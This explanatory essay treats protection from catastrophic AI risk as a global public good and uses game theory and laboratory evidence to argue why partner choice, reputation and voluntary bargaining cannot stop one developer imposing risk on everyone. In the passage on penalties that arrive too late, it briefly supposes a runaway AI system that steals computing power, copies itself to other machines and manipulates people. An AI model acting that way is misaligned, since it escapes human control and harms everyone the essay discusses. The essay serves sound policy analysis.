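# Global public goods and catastrophic AI risk: why choosing one's partners cannot prevent harms imposed on everyone

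## Public goods, reciprocity and partner choice

Economists call a good public if it is non-excludable, meaning that its supplier cannot keep non-payers from enjoying it, and non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Street lighting and national defence have both properties. A global public good is one whose benefits reach people in all or nearly all countries, such as a stable climate or a low risk of world war. Protection against a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is another global public good. As with the others, those who pay for it cannot charge the rest, so each party gains by letting others pay.

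Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of harm to whole societies or to humanity at large. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) warned that weak actors could misuse AI to cause mass destruction, strong actors could use it to concentrate power, and people could lose control of AI systems. He argued that societies must manage the technology as a global public good. Bostrom had earlier argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that reductions in the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, are global public goods, so markets may supply too little of them. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot pay or bargain for them.

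People have long protected themselves from those who take without giving by no longer dealing with them. This works well in trade and friendship, but much less well against a company or state that endangers people it has no dealings with.

### Public goods, commons and externalities

The American economist Paul Samuelson defined public goods mathematically in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). The amounts of bread that individuals eat add up to the total baked, but every person consumes the whole output of a public good. If X is the amount supplied and xᵢ is the amount that person i enjoys, then xᵢ = X for everyone. A community should therefore keep buying a public good until the cost of one more unit equals that unit's combined value to all its members. A person who buys alone stops much earlier, when the cost equals what the unit is worth to him.

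Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits the two-part textbook definition to Richard Musgrave, who first used the two criteria together in 1969. Mancur Olson had already published *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which he defined collective goods by the infeasibility of exclusion and extended the argument from public finance to collective action in general.

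It is also hard to exclude people from a commons, but its use is rival, since fish that one fleet catches on the high seas are no longer available to others. The danger is therefore overuse, whereas the danger with a public good is that too little of it is produced. Club goods, such as theatre performances and satellite networks, are non-rival but excludable, so their owners can charge for access.

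An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* gives the example of a factory whose sulphur and soot raise the odds of lung disease among residents downwind. The owner and customers agree on price and output, and the residents have no say. A developer that trains a dangerous AI model imposes such a cost, potentially on everyone, and would contribute to a public good by not training it.

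Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. *The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the conditions that produce it: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice hardly affects what the others do.

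Suppose ten countries can each spend 100 on lowering a shared risk, and each contribution is worth 30 to every country, including the one that pays. One contribution costs 100 and yields 300 for the group, but the country that pays gets back only 30, a net loss of 70. If all ten pay, each gains 200, but a country that stays out while the other nine pay gains 270. Each country is therefore 70 better off not paying, whatever the others do, and if every country acts on that, the group gets nothing.

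David Hume described the same difficulty in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project would fail if he didn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Musgrave added in 1939 that when there are many contributors, one of them can pay less without noticeably affecting the supply, and so without provoking reprisals. Olson thought that the problem grows with the size of the group, but that an organisation can get round it by offering a private benefit only to members. For example, a union cannot stop non-members from receiving the higher wage it negotiates, but it can reserve cheaper insurance for its members.

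### Four ways to supply a public good

How hard a public good is to supply depends on how individual contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules, under which the supply equals the sum of the contributions, the smallest one or the largest one. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the idea to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and added goods that depend on countries not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reprinted his classification, which also includes common technical standards, where enforcement is easy.

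| Supply rule | What decides the supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating smallpox |
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Mutual restraint | Whether every party refrains | Non-use of nuclear weapons |

Smallpox is a clear example of the weakest-link rule. Every country had to keep vaccinating until health workers had ended transmission in the last one, and only then could countries gain from stopping. In asteroid defence, by contrast, one successful deflection protects the whole planet, and any second attempt is wasted.

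Hirshleifer found that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule, and worse under the best-shot rule, than when supply depends on total effort. Under the weakest-link rule, a laggard lowers the supply for himself as well as everyone else, so he has a reason to keep up. Under the best-shot rule, each party hopes that someone else will provide the good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play such games in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. Hirshleifer also thought that the weakest-link incentive explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his part.

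This seems to clash with AI Impacts' view, following Barrett, that some country will probably pay for asteroid defence, but the two claims cover different cases. If one rich country values the protection at more than its full cost, it will pay for it alone, however much it resents the free riders. If no single party values the good that highly, everyone waits. The weakest-link result is also limited, because it assumes that each party wants to keep up and can afford to. A poor country may value eradication and still be unable to run the campaign.

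Mutual restraint resembles the weakest-link rule in that one party can spoil the result for all, but the remedy differs. The country that holds up an eradication campaign often lacks money or clinics, which others can supply, whereas a country that breaks a ban on nuclear tests expects to gain from it. Barrett's table therefore lists restraint as needing no cost sharing but being hard to enforce.

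### The goods inside "AI safety"

The phrase "AI safety" covers several goods that follow different rules. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and partner institutions, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) found that international statements differ on what the good is. The scientists who signed the Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety said it was safety protocols and verification methods, while the signatories of the Manhattan Declaration said it was scientific understanding of AI.

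Safety knowledge comes closest to the single-best-effort rule. One group might discover how to prove that a system will stay within set limits, and every developer could then use the method. AI Impacts put the technical problem of making a very capable AI system safe in the same class as asteroid defence, and expected governments to make a serious attempt at it if they were not racing one another. But an owner can withhold knowledge, at least for a time. Blomquist and colleagues expect states to keep some safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing them would make everyone safer. They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which research into how a model works internally may improve oversight of it but also help someone build a more powerful and riskier one. A country that shares its safety research may therefore help a rival build such a model. Some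 safety work, such as procedures for reporting incidents or tools that detect harmful content, avoids this problem.

By contrast, nobody can transfer restraint from dangerous development or restrict access to it. It exists only while every capable party refrains, so one defector can undo it for all the others. AI Impacts applied the mutual-restraint class to a related danger, that a government controlling a vastly superhuman AI system would keep the benefits for its own country or its allies. That analysis assumed governments would lead development, but companies lead it at present, which increases the number of parties that have to refrain. Blomquist and colleagues applied the other three supply rules to AI but not mutual restraint, though their weakest-link case, in which unsafe development anywhere endangers everyone, partly overlaps with it.

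Incident response combines different kinds of goods. Barrett classed suppressing a disease outbreak at its source as a single best effort, and by analogy one competent team that shuts down a runaway AI system protects people everywhere. But noticing the incident in time depends on the worst-monitored place where such systems run. Blomquist and colleagues regard response protocols as strongly public, since one organisation can copy another's without the other losing anything, while the trained people who carry them out are scarce and can be in only one place at a time.

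Bengio's claim is about AI itself. A model that customers reach through a paid account is excludable, so his phrase makes most sense as a proposal for how societies should govern the technology. Slides from his 2025 talk support this reading, since he argues there that market forces and national competition alone cannot manage it.

Describing AI safety as a good that all humanity must supply may excuse the handful of companies and states that create most of the danger. Blomquist and colleagues raise this serious objection themselves, and add that companies may invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. Both concerns are about who should bear the burden of caution. The incentive problem remains, because a leading developer that bears the whole burden still receives only a small part of the benefit.

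### Reciprocity between two parties

Game theorists study such incentives in their simplest form with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets the payoff T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For example, if T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. The ten countries above face the many-player version of this game.

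In the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for the stag alone is worth nothing. A hunter who is sure of the other's help prefers the stag, but takes the hare if they think the chance of that help is below 75 per cent. The hunt can therefore fail through mistrust even though neither hunter wants to cheat a reliable partner.

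What would make AI developers slow down depends on which of the two games they are in. In a stag hunt, each would slow down once it was sure that the others would, so reliable information could be most of what they need. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race to get ahead even if it were certain of its rivals' restraint, and only a change in the payoffs would stop it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, draws a similar line between situations where private and collective interests diverge and those where they converge, and notes that cooperation is easier when they converge. Blomquist and colleagues think that states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each fears that while it puts resources into safety, competitors will put theirs into offensive AI. But that fear would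 produce the same behaviour in a stag hunt, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which game states are in.

Repetition can make cooperation possible even in a true prisoner's dilemma. In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Michael Taylor reads Hobbes as considering, in effect, a single play of the game, and Hume as counting future benefits at a discount. The modern version expresses this discount as a discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round away. It is low if the player is impatient or the relationship may soon end.

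Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for good. Unbroken cooperation is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which comes to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the cheater loses in each later round. With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperation collapses because it is worth only 5, while cheating is worth about 5.7.

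Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who expect the worst of each other can go on defecting forever, since neither gains by being the only one to stop. In this respect the repeated dilemma somewhat resembles a stag hunt. The threat also has to be harsh. If each player merely copies the other's last move (tit for tat), a cheat can alternate between T and S, and with these payoffs the threshold rises to two thirds. Each player must also be able to see what the other did. Punishment also hurts the punisher, whose payoff drops from R to P along with the cheat's.

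### Partner choice

The repeated dilemma assumes that two players cannot leave each other, but in ordinary life people usually can. The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed a theory of partner choice in a 1994 paper and in *Biological Markets* (1995). They argued that when animals can choose among partners, supply and demand govern how much each side gives, as in a market for goods. The standard illustration is cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger reef fish but sometimes cheat by biting off healthy mucus. Client fish that range over several cleaning stations can go to another station after a bite, and cleaners tend to serve them ahead of clients that can reach only one.

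Pat Barclay applied the idea to people in *Strategies for Cooperation in Biological Markets, Especially for Humans* (2013). A person's value as a partner depends on how much he can benefit others and how willing he is to do so. People therefore compete to be generous, and to be seen to be generous, to attract good partners. In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber traced the human sense of fairness to the same competition. Someone who claims too large a share of a joint venture loses partners to those who claim less, and someone who accepts too little does worse than he could elsewhere. Between people with equally good alternatives, these pressures push the division towards equal shares. Whether morality evolved this way is disputed, but the account of the incentives does not depend on it.

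We can include the effect of leaving in the repeated-game formula by replacing P with V, the cheat's payoff per round after the partner has gone. The threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − V). If nobody else will deal with the cheat and V is 0, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and less patient players can be trusted. If the cheat soon finds new partners who have heard nothing and V is 2.5, it rises to 0.8. At V = 3 the cheat earns as much in later rounds as he would have by cooperating, so no δ below 1 will deter him. Whether partner choice deters cheating therefore depends heavily on reputation and on how much the cheat needs the people who can shut him out.

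Trade and friendship usually meet these demands. A buyer who gets short weight can go to other shops and warn his neighbours. Friends know a great deal about one another's conduct, and few people can do without friends altogether. Leaving also requires little sacrifice. In a locked pair, the injured party has to go through rounds of mutual defection to punish the other, whereas a buyer who switches shops goes back to earning something near R at once and needs no public spirit to punish the cheat. The old shopkeeper also can't give him short weight again. But the residents downwind of a factory were never its customers, and they go on breathing its smoke whether or not anyone else stops buying.

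## Why sanctions between pairs do not stop a harm to everyone

The residents downwind had no business to withdraw, but an AI developer's investors, suppliers and customers do, and they face the same risk as everyone else. Whether they could stop the developer by leaving depends on how much it needs them and what they would lose.

### A developer with three partners

Suppose a developer is considering a risky step, such as training a model that it may not be able to control. The developer values the step at 10, after allowing for the danger to itself, but the step imposes an expected loss of 1 on each of 100 other people. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so this could be a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. The others' combined expected loss is 100, ten times the developer's gain.

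Three of the hundred are the developer's partners, perhaps an investor, a cloud-computing company and a large customer. Each relationship is worth 2 to the developer and 2 to the partner. If all three partners leave over the risky step, the developer loses 6 but is still 4 better off than if it had held back. Six such partners, worth 12 in total to the developer, would be enough to deter it.

The partners also have little reason to leave. A partner earns 2 if it stays and expects to lose 1 if the step goes ahead.

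| | The step goes ahead | The developer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Partner stays | 1 | 2 |
| Partner leaves | −1 | 0 |

A partner does better by 2 if it stays, in either column. It would stay even if its exit alone would stop the step, because leaving would lower its total from 1 to 0: it would lose 2 to avoid a harm of 1. The other 97 people would prefer that it leave, but they have no dealings with the developer to withdraw.

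The hundred people could instead pay the developer not to take the step. If each contributes 0.11, they raise 11, which is more than the 10 the step is worth to the developer, and each is still 0.89 better off than if the step were taken. But ninety-nine contributions raise 10.89, which is still enough, so each person would rather let the others pay. Up to nine people can drop out before the offer falls below 10, but if everyone expects to be one of those nine, nobody pays.

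The result depends partly on the numbers. A partner who took the risk seriously might put the cost to himself at 3 rather than 1, and he would then leave if his exit alone stopped the step. It would not, because even three exits take only 6 from a gain of 10, however frightened the partners are. A frightened partner who left would therefore give up 2 without stopping the step.

### Who pays for the punishment

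If the developer had seven partners, any six could stop the step by leaving. The seventh could stay, keep its 2 and enjoy the same safety. Leaving others to bear the burden of punishing those who do harm is called second-order free riding. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain in *Why People Punish Defectors* that punishers supply a public good, so someone who cooperates in the main task but never punishes does better than they do. Punishing the non-punishers creates the same problem again, because someone has to bear that burden too.

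Henrich and Boyd thought that the usual explanations of punishment avoided the problem. Some theorists let a state do the punishing, which shifts the burden elsewhere. Others assume that punishing does the punisher no harm, or that those who fail to punish are themselves punished, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd proposed instead that people copy whoever is most successful, but also conform to what most people around them do. Without punishment, conformity would need more than half the weight in people's choices to sustain cooperation, which is implausible because new practices could then never spread. But where most people already cooperate and punish, the only defections are rare mistakes, so punishers seldom have to punish anyone. If people make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, and punishing harms the punisher half as much as the person punished, conformity needs a weight of only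 about half of 1 per cent.

This account may explain how villages maintain their norms, but it helps less with AI developers because it assumes that punishment is already common and then requires cooperation to spread from one group to the next.

In ordinary life, people who leave a free rider at least protect themselves. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, withdrawal prevents exploitation but forfeits the gains from working together, while punishment keeps those gains but allows second-order free riding, in which people leave the punishing to others. A partner that leaves the AI developer loses the gains from cooperation and is still exposed to the risk the developer creates.

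Replacement partners weaken the sanction further. If the developer can replace each of three departing partners with one worth 1.5, its loss falls from 6 to 1.5. The newcomers need not be reckless, since each gains from the deal and faces the same risk whether or not it joins. A boycott also makes staying more profitable, because a developer short of money or computing power will offer better terms to the partners who remain. A developer that endangers the whole world may still be honest with its customers, so a reputation for recklessness need not deter new partners.

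### Reciprocity in larger groups

Two partners can sustain cooperation by answering defection with defection. In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled whether this also works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. Henrich and Boyd summarise the result: natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related. At 100 or 1,000 members, cooperation that rests only on reciprocity and kinship is virtually impossible. *When Punishment Pays* attributes the difficulty to retaliation, which in a pair harms only the defector but in a group damages cooperation among everyone else.

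Cooperation is fragile when each player cooperates only as long as all the others do. If each player defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a pair gets through 98 per cent of rounds without a mistake, a group of ten 90 per cent and a group of a hundred only 37 per cent. A rule that tolerates some defectors survives mistakes, but each player is then tempted to be one of those defectors.

Later work has qualified the result. Takezawa's *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'* found that it changes significantly if players gradually adjust their contributions to the group's average instead of switching between full cooperation and none. Schonmann and Boyd's *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016) found that cooperation can spread even when it starts out rare in large groups, if cooperators are somewhat more likely than chance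 to end up together. Modest relatedness is enough if players insist only that a small fraction of the group cooperates, but it has to be high if they insist that nearly everyone does.

Restraint from dangerous development is closer to the second case, because one defector can undo it. These models describe how behaviour spreads by selection, but companies and governments can also write contracts and laws. The group-size result is a reason for caution about relying on reciprocity without them.

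### Many actors with small risks

A sanction that works on one developer does not reduce the risk from the others. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of ten, or 81.7 per cent, so the combined risk is 18.3 per cent. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the combined risk falls only to 16.6 per cent. If all ten halve their risk, it falls to 9.6 per cent. The percentages are illustrative, and independence is a strong assumption. Developers that use similar methods may share the same flaw, so their risks would overlap and the total would be lower.

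Even unselfish actors can be dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups whose members all want the common good and can each act alone. Each member estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, one member who mistakenly estimates it as positive is enough to make the initiative happen. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

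Let V be the true value, N the number of agents and F(x) the probability that an agent's error is no greater than x. One agent holds back with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If an action's true value, V, is −1 and each agent's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one does so rises to 58 per cent with five agents and 82 per cent with ten, although no individual is more reckless. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The grazier Thomas Austin thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

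Partner choice does little to deter someone who believes he is about to save millions of lives, because he will accept the loss of three business partners.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that agents in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, or each could demand a higher estimate before acting. When the true value is drawn from a normal distribution around zero, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, instead of 0. They could also vote. If the five agents above follow the majority, they wrongly go ahead only about 3 per cent of the time. American microbiologists decided collectively by consensus. They suspended research on recombinant DNA in 1974, and a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year.

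Whistleblowers are an objection to deciding such actions by vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues replied that many outsiders might have voted in favour, and that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well. But this makes the result depend on who votes. They describe a case in which two of three capable agents favour an initiative that almost all of the millions affected oppose, and leave open whether the millions should have a say. They also consider a country that is determined to go ahead with geoengineering whatever the vote. Excluding it from the vote might encourage others to comply, but would matter little to a country that can act alone.

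### Penalties that arrive too late

In a repeated game, partners punish a cheat in later rounds, but a catastrophe could mean that there are no later rounds. Suppose the expected loss of 1 is a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, and the three partners threaten to leave if the catastrophe happens. If it destroys their businesses, the threat adds no deterrent. If their businesses survive, the developer faces a 1 per cent chance of losing 6, an expected loss of 0.06. If the partners instead leave as soon as the developer takes the risky step, it loses 6 for certain. The penalty therefore has to fall on the risky act, before anyone knows whether it will do harm. This makes the penalty harder to defend, because 99 times in 100 the developer can point out that nothing went wrong.

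Shared danger also gives everyone less reason to protect their future dealings. In the repeated game, a player who could cheat and then find new partners worth 2.5 a round would cooperate only if his discount factor was at least 0.8. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore cooperate. But if a round lasts a year and the ten actors above create an 18.3 per cent chance of no next round, his effective discount factor drops to 0.9 × 0.817, or about 0.74, and he cheats.

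*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development does not meet the conditions for cooperation in a repeated game. It includes among these conditions that the game never ends. That is too strict, since players need only think another round is likely enough, but a serious risk of catastrophe makes another round less likely.

Unlike a dishonest buyer, who still needs someone to sell to him, a runaway AI system (one that acts outside its developer's control) may not need a willing partner. It could steal computing power, copy itself to other machines, or manipulate people who do not know what they are dealing with.

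Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book on cooperation and technology, argues that nobody need worry about the goals of future AI systems as long as the systems can pursue them only through voluntary dealings. It says their drives to survive and to acquire resources become a problem "when involuntary actions are possible". It therefore recommends secure computers and many systems that hold one another in check, so that none grows to rival the rest of the world. Better security would help, because a system that cannot steal computing power has to get it from a willing owner. But fighting a runaway system takes a lot of resources and protects everyone, so the owners of the other systems would again have a reason to leave the job to someone else.

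### Bargaining among everyone affected

The levy in the example resembles a solution that economists associate with Ronald Coase, author of *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). On the usual reading of his theorem, people who can bargain and enforce agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. The step costs others 100 and brings the developer 10, so some deals would leave everyone better off, and somebody should propose one. Economists disagree about how far this applies in practice. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) found that six environmental economics textbooks treated the theorem as a curiosity with little practical value, while eight took a contrasting view.

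Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, found a gap in the argument. If agreements are voluntary, joining the negotiations must be voluntary too. They therefore split the game into two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and those who do then bargain.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the developer asks for 11 to hold back. Twelve people could pay about 0.92 each, and each would be 0.08 better off. A thirteenth has no reason to join, because the twelve will pay anyway. If twenty people take part, any one of them would do better to leave and let the other nineteen pay. So at best twelve people pay for the safety of a hundred, and at worst nobody takes part, because one person alone could not afford the price. If taking part also requires time and travel worth 0.1 to each person, even the twelve would end up worse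 off, so they would not take part.

Dixit and Olson found the same fragility in their model. Its outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient one. They then outlined a form of coercion that restored efficiency. In the example, a compulsory levy would restore it because everyone would pay 0.11 and nobody could gain by staying away.

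People may do better than the theory predicts. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested the two-stage game in the laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting the players talk beforehand made little difference.

In a laboratory experiment, though, everyone affected is a player. The economist Randall Holcombe argues that people who face high transaction costs are left out of the exchanges that produce public policy. A developer, its investors and a government can meet in one room, but the 97 outsiders would find it much harder to join them.

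An offer of 11 for holding back would also attract others who had never planned to take the step. It would be better to give the 100 a legal right to safety. The developer would then have to buy their consent, and its gain of 10 could not cover a harm of 100. If the bargaining broke down, the step would not happen. But this right needs an authority that can enforce it against the developer, wherever the developer is. And if every person had a veto, one objector could block a step that benefited nearly everyone.

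### Reputation and small groups

A developer might hold back from risky development to protect its reputation with people it hopes to deal with later. In an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2002), people alternated between contributing to a common pool and deciding whether to help one another. Contributions stayed high because players tended to refuse help to those who had given little. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd (2004) used a model to show how refusing help could avoid second-order free riding, in which people leave the punishing to others. Helping uses up resources, so someone who refuses to help a free rider keeps those resources, and does not lose their good reputation if others think the refusal is justified.

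But unless its exit would stop the step, a partner that shuns the developer avoids none of the harm and loses a relationship worth 2. It would then leave only if protecting its reputation were worth more than 2. Customers could give it that reason by boycotting any company that served the developer, which would give some of the 97 outsiders influence. Even so, the developer would hold back only if it lost more than 4 in other business, on top of the 6 from its partners.

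Reputation also depends on information. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that keeping track of everyone's reputation takes much more effort as a group grows. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* contrasts this with the argument that larger groups bring more competition for partners, which gives people a stronger reason to appear generous. It is harder to find out what the leading AI developers do on their own computers than to know who they are.

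LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, argue for small groups. They simulated a population of 100, which can stand for AI researchers, divided into groups of up to 20. Each researcher could either make some sacrifice to follow an ethical norm or ignore it. If too few members of a group complied, everyone in that group risked losing part of their wealth. Researchers tended to copy others who were doing better. Cooperation did best when it required little sacrifice, when the perceived risk and severity of failure were high, and when groups were small. Group size mattered because one person's choice often decides whether a small group succeeds but has little effect in a large one. LaCroix and Mohseni infer that letting cooperators freely join one another would also help, though they did not simulate this.

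The model assumes that the loss falls only on the group that failed, which does not fit a global catastrophe. Suppose compliance costs a tenth of a researcher's wealth and failure costs half. If the loss stays within the group that failed, members of careful groups keep 0.9 of their wealth and members of careless groups keep 0.5, so people copy the careful. If one group's failure hurts everybody, careful people keep 0.4 and careless people still keep 0.5, so people copy the careless.

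The result is therefore more useful for harms that stay inside a laboratory or a profession, such as a scandal that costs a research group its funding. LaCroix and Mohseni acknowledge that small groups are hard to arrange for a worldwide agreement, and suggest that UNESCO, with its 193 member states, could set a common framework and let each state fill in the details. Small numbers could also help because few companies can train the most capable models, so the group that has to hold back is small even though everyone is at risk. But free partner choice is a weakness here, because the developer that most needs restraining can decline to join.

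### A supplier the developer cannot replace

Now suppose that one supplier's business is worth 12 to the developer, perhaps because it makes a chip that nobody else can. The relationship is still worth 2 to the supplier, which also faces the expected harm of 1. The developer would gain 10 from the step and lose 12 if the supplier left, so the supplier could deter the step by itself. But it has no motive to leave, because it would give up 2 to avoid a harm of 1.

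If the developer believed the supplier's threat, it would hold back, and the supplier would keep its 2 and avoid the loss of 1. But the developer can work out that, once it has taken the step, the supplier will lose by carrying out the threat. The supplier could also use its position to raise its price and take a share of the 10, and it would then profit from the step.

A small fine or payment would be enough to change the supplier's decision. The supplier is better off by 1 if it keeps supplying the developer, so a fine of more than 1 for doing so would make it leave. So would a payment of just over 1 from the other 99 people, which is about 0.01 each, or roughly a tenth of the levy. If the supplier has a binding duty to leave, the developer will hold back, and the supplier will probably never have to leave. But someone has to impose the fine or collect the payment, and each of the 99 would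 rather someone else did it.

Exclusion can therefore stop a harm to everyone, but it needs coordination unless one partner is indispensable and has a reason to act. Suppose the developer has six partners worth 2 each. If it thinks each is 80 per cent likely to leave, it expects to lose 9.6, which is less than it would gain, so it takes the step. If it is sure all six will leave, it expects to lose 12 and holds back. A treaty can provide that assurance, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

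Exclusion also deters the developer only if being shut out would lose it more than it gains from the step. Losing the supplier, worth 12 to the developer, is enough only while there is no good substitute. If a rival supplier can offer a replacement worth 3, the loss falls to 9 and the developer once again gains overall by taking the step.

Even then, the supplier has to be able to see the step. If it notices with probability q, the developer expects to lose 12q, so q has to exceed 83 per cent to deter it. If the supplier's business were worth 40 to the developer, q would only have to exceed 25 per cent. Greater dependence on the supplier can make up for poor observation, up to a point.

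Finally, exclusion has to take effect before the harm does. A company that rents out computing power can cut off a training run halfway through, but a chip maker that stops deliveries leaves the developer with the chips it has already bought.

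## Laboratory games in which a group must avert a shared loss

The worked examples so far assumed that people act only on their own expected gains. Researchers have tested this by giving small groups real money that they could lose together. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each member of 30 groups of six students. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and they never got that money back. They saw what the others gave but could not talk to them. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, the chance that they would lose everything they had left was 90 per cent in ten of the groups, 50 per cent in another ten and 10 per cent in the last ten.

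| Risk of loss if the group misses the target | Expected money per player if nobody pays | Money per player if all pay €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, players could expect to keep more money by not paying, and no group reached the target. Half the groups still failed when the risk was 90 per cent, even though each player would have been €16 better off on average if everyone had paid a fair share.

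This could happen without anyone being reckless. A player who gave only €10 would keep €30 if the others made up the difference, so each had a reason to wait. But a group could raise at most €24 a round. If it had collected only €60 after seven rounds, it needed another €60 from the last three, when it could raise at most €72. A player with €20 left in the last round would give €4 if he knew that it would decide the outcome, since he would then keep €16 for certain instead of an expected €2. But if either of two players could fill the gap, each might leave it to the other.

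Communication helps groups avert the loss. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a similar game in which players twice made non-binding announcements of how much they meant to give. Groups that missed the target were certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money, which is the same expected loss as a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Nine out of ten groups reached a known target of $120. This game differed from the earlier one in other ways too, but Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues that tested communication directly. For three rounds, the software made three players in each group pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, which left the second three richer. Without communication, the richer players went on paying less. When players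 could make pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up for it, the poor believed them, and far more groups succeeded.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found similar benefits from communication even in culturally mixed groups. Communication helped cooperative players keep cooperating when their group fell behind, but it did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders.

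### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In these games, players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups play without that knowledge. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), which reports their first experiment, found that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but not when they were unsure of the threshold, the point at which the loss would happen.

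In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to undermine collective action. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, then bought chips once.

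When the group knew that it needed 150 chips, it faced a coordination problem. Suppose the other nine players have bought a total of 135 chips. If the tenth buys 14 chips instead of 15, he saves €1 but forgoes the €0.05 return on the last chip and loses €15, so he does best to buy all 15. But if he expects the others to buy nothing, he will buy nothing too, because he cannot reach 150 alone. As in the stag hunt, players want to contribute if they can rely on the others to do so.

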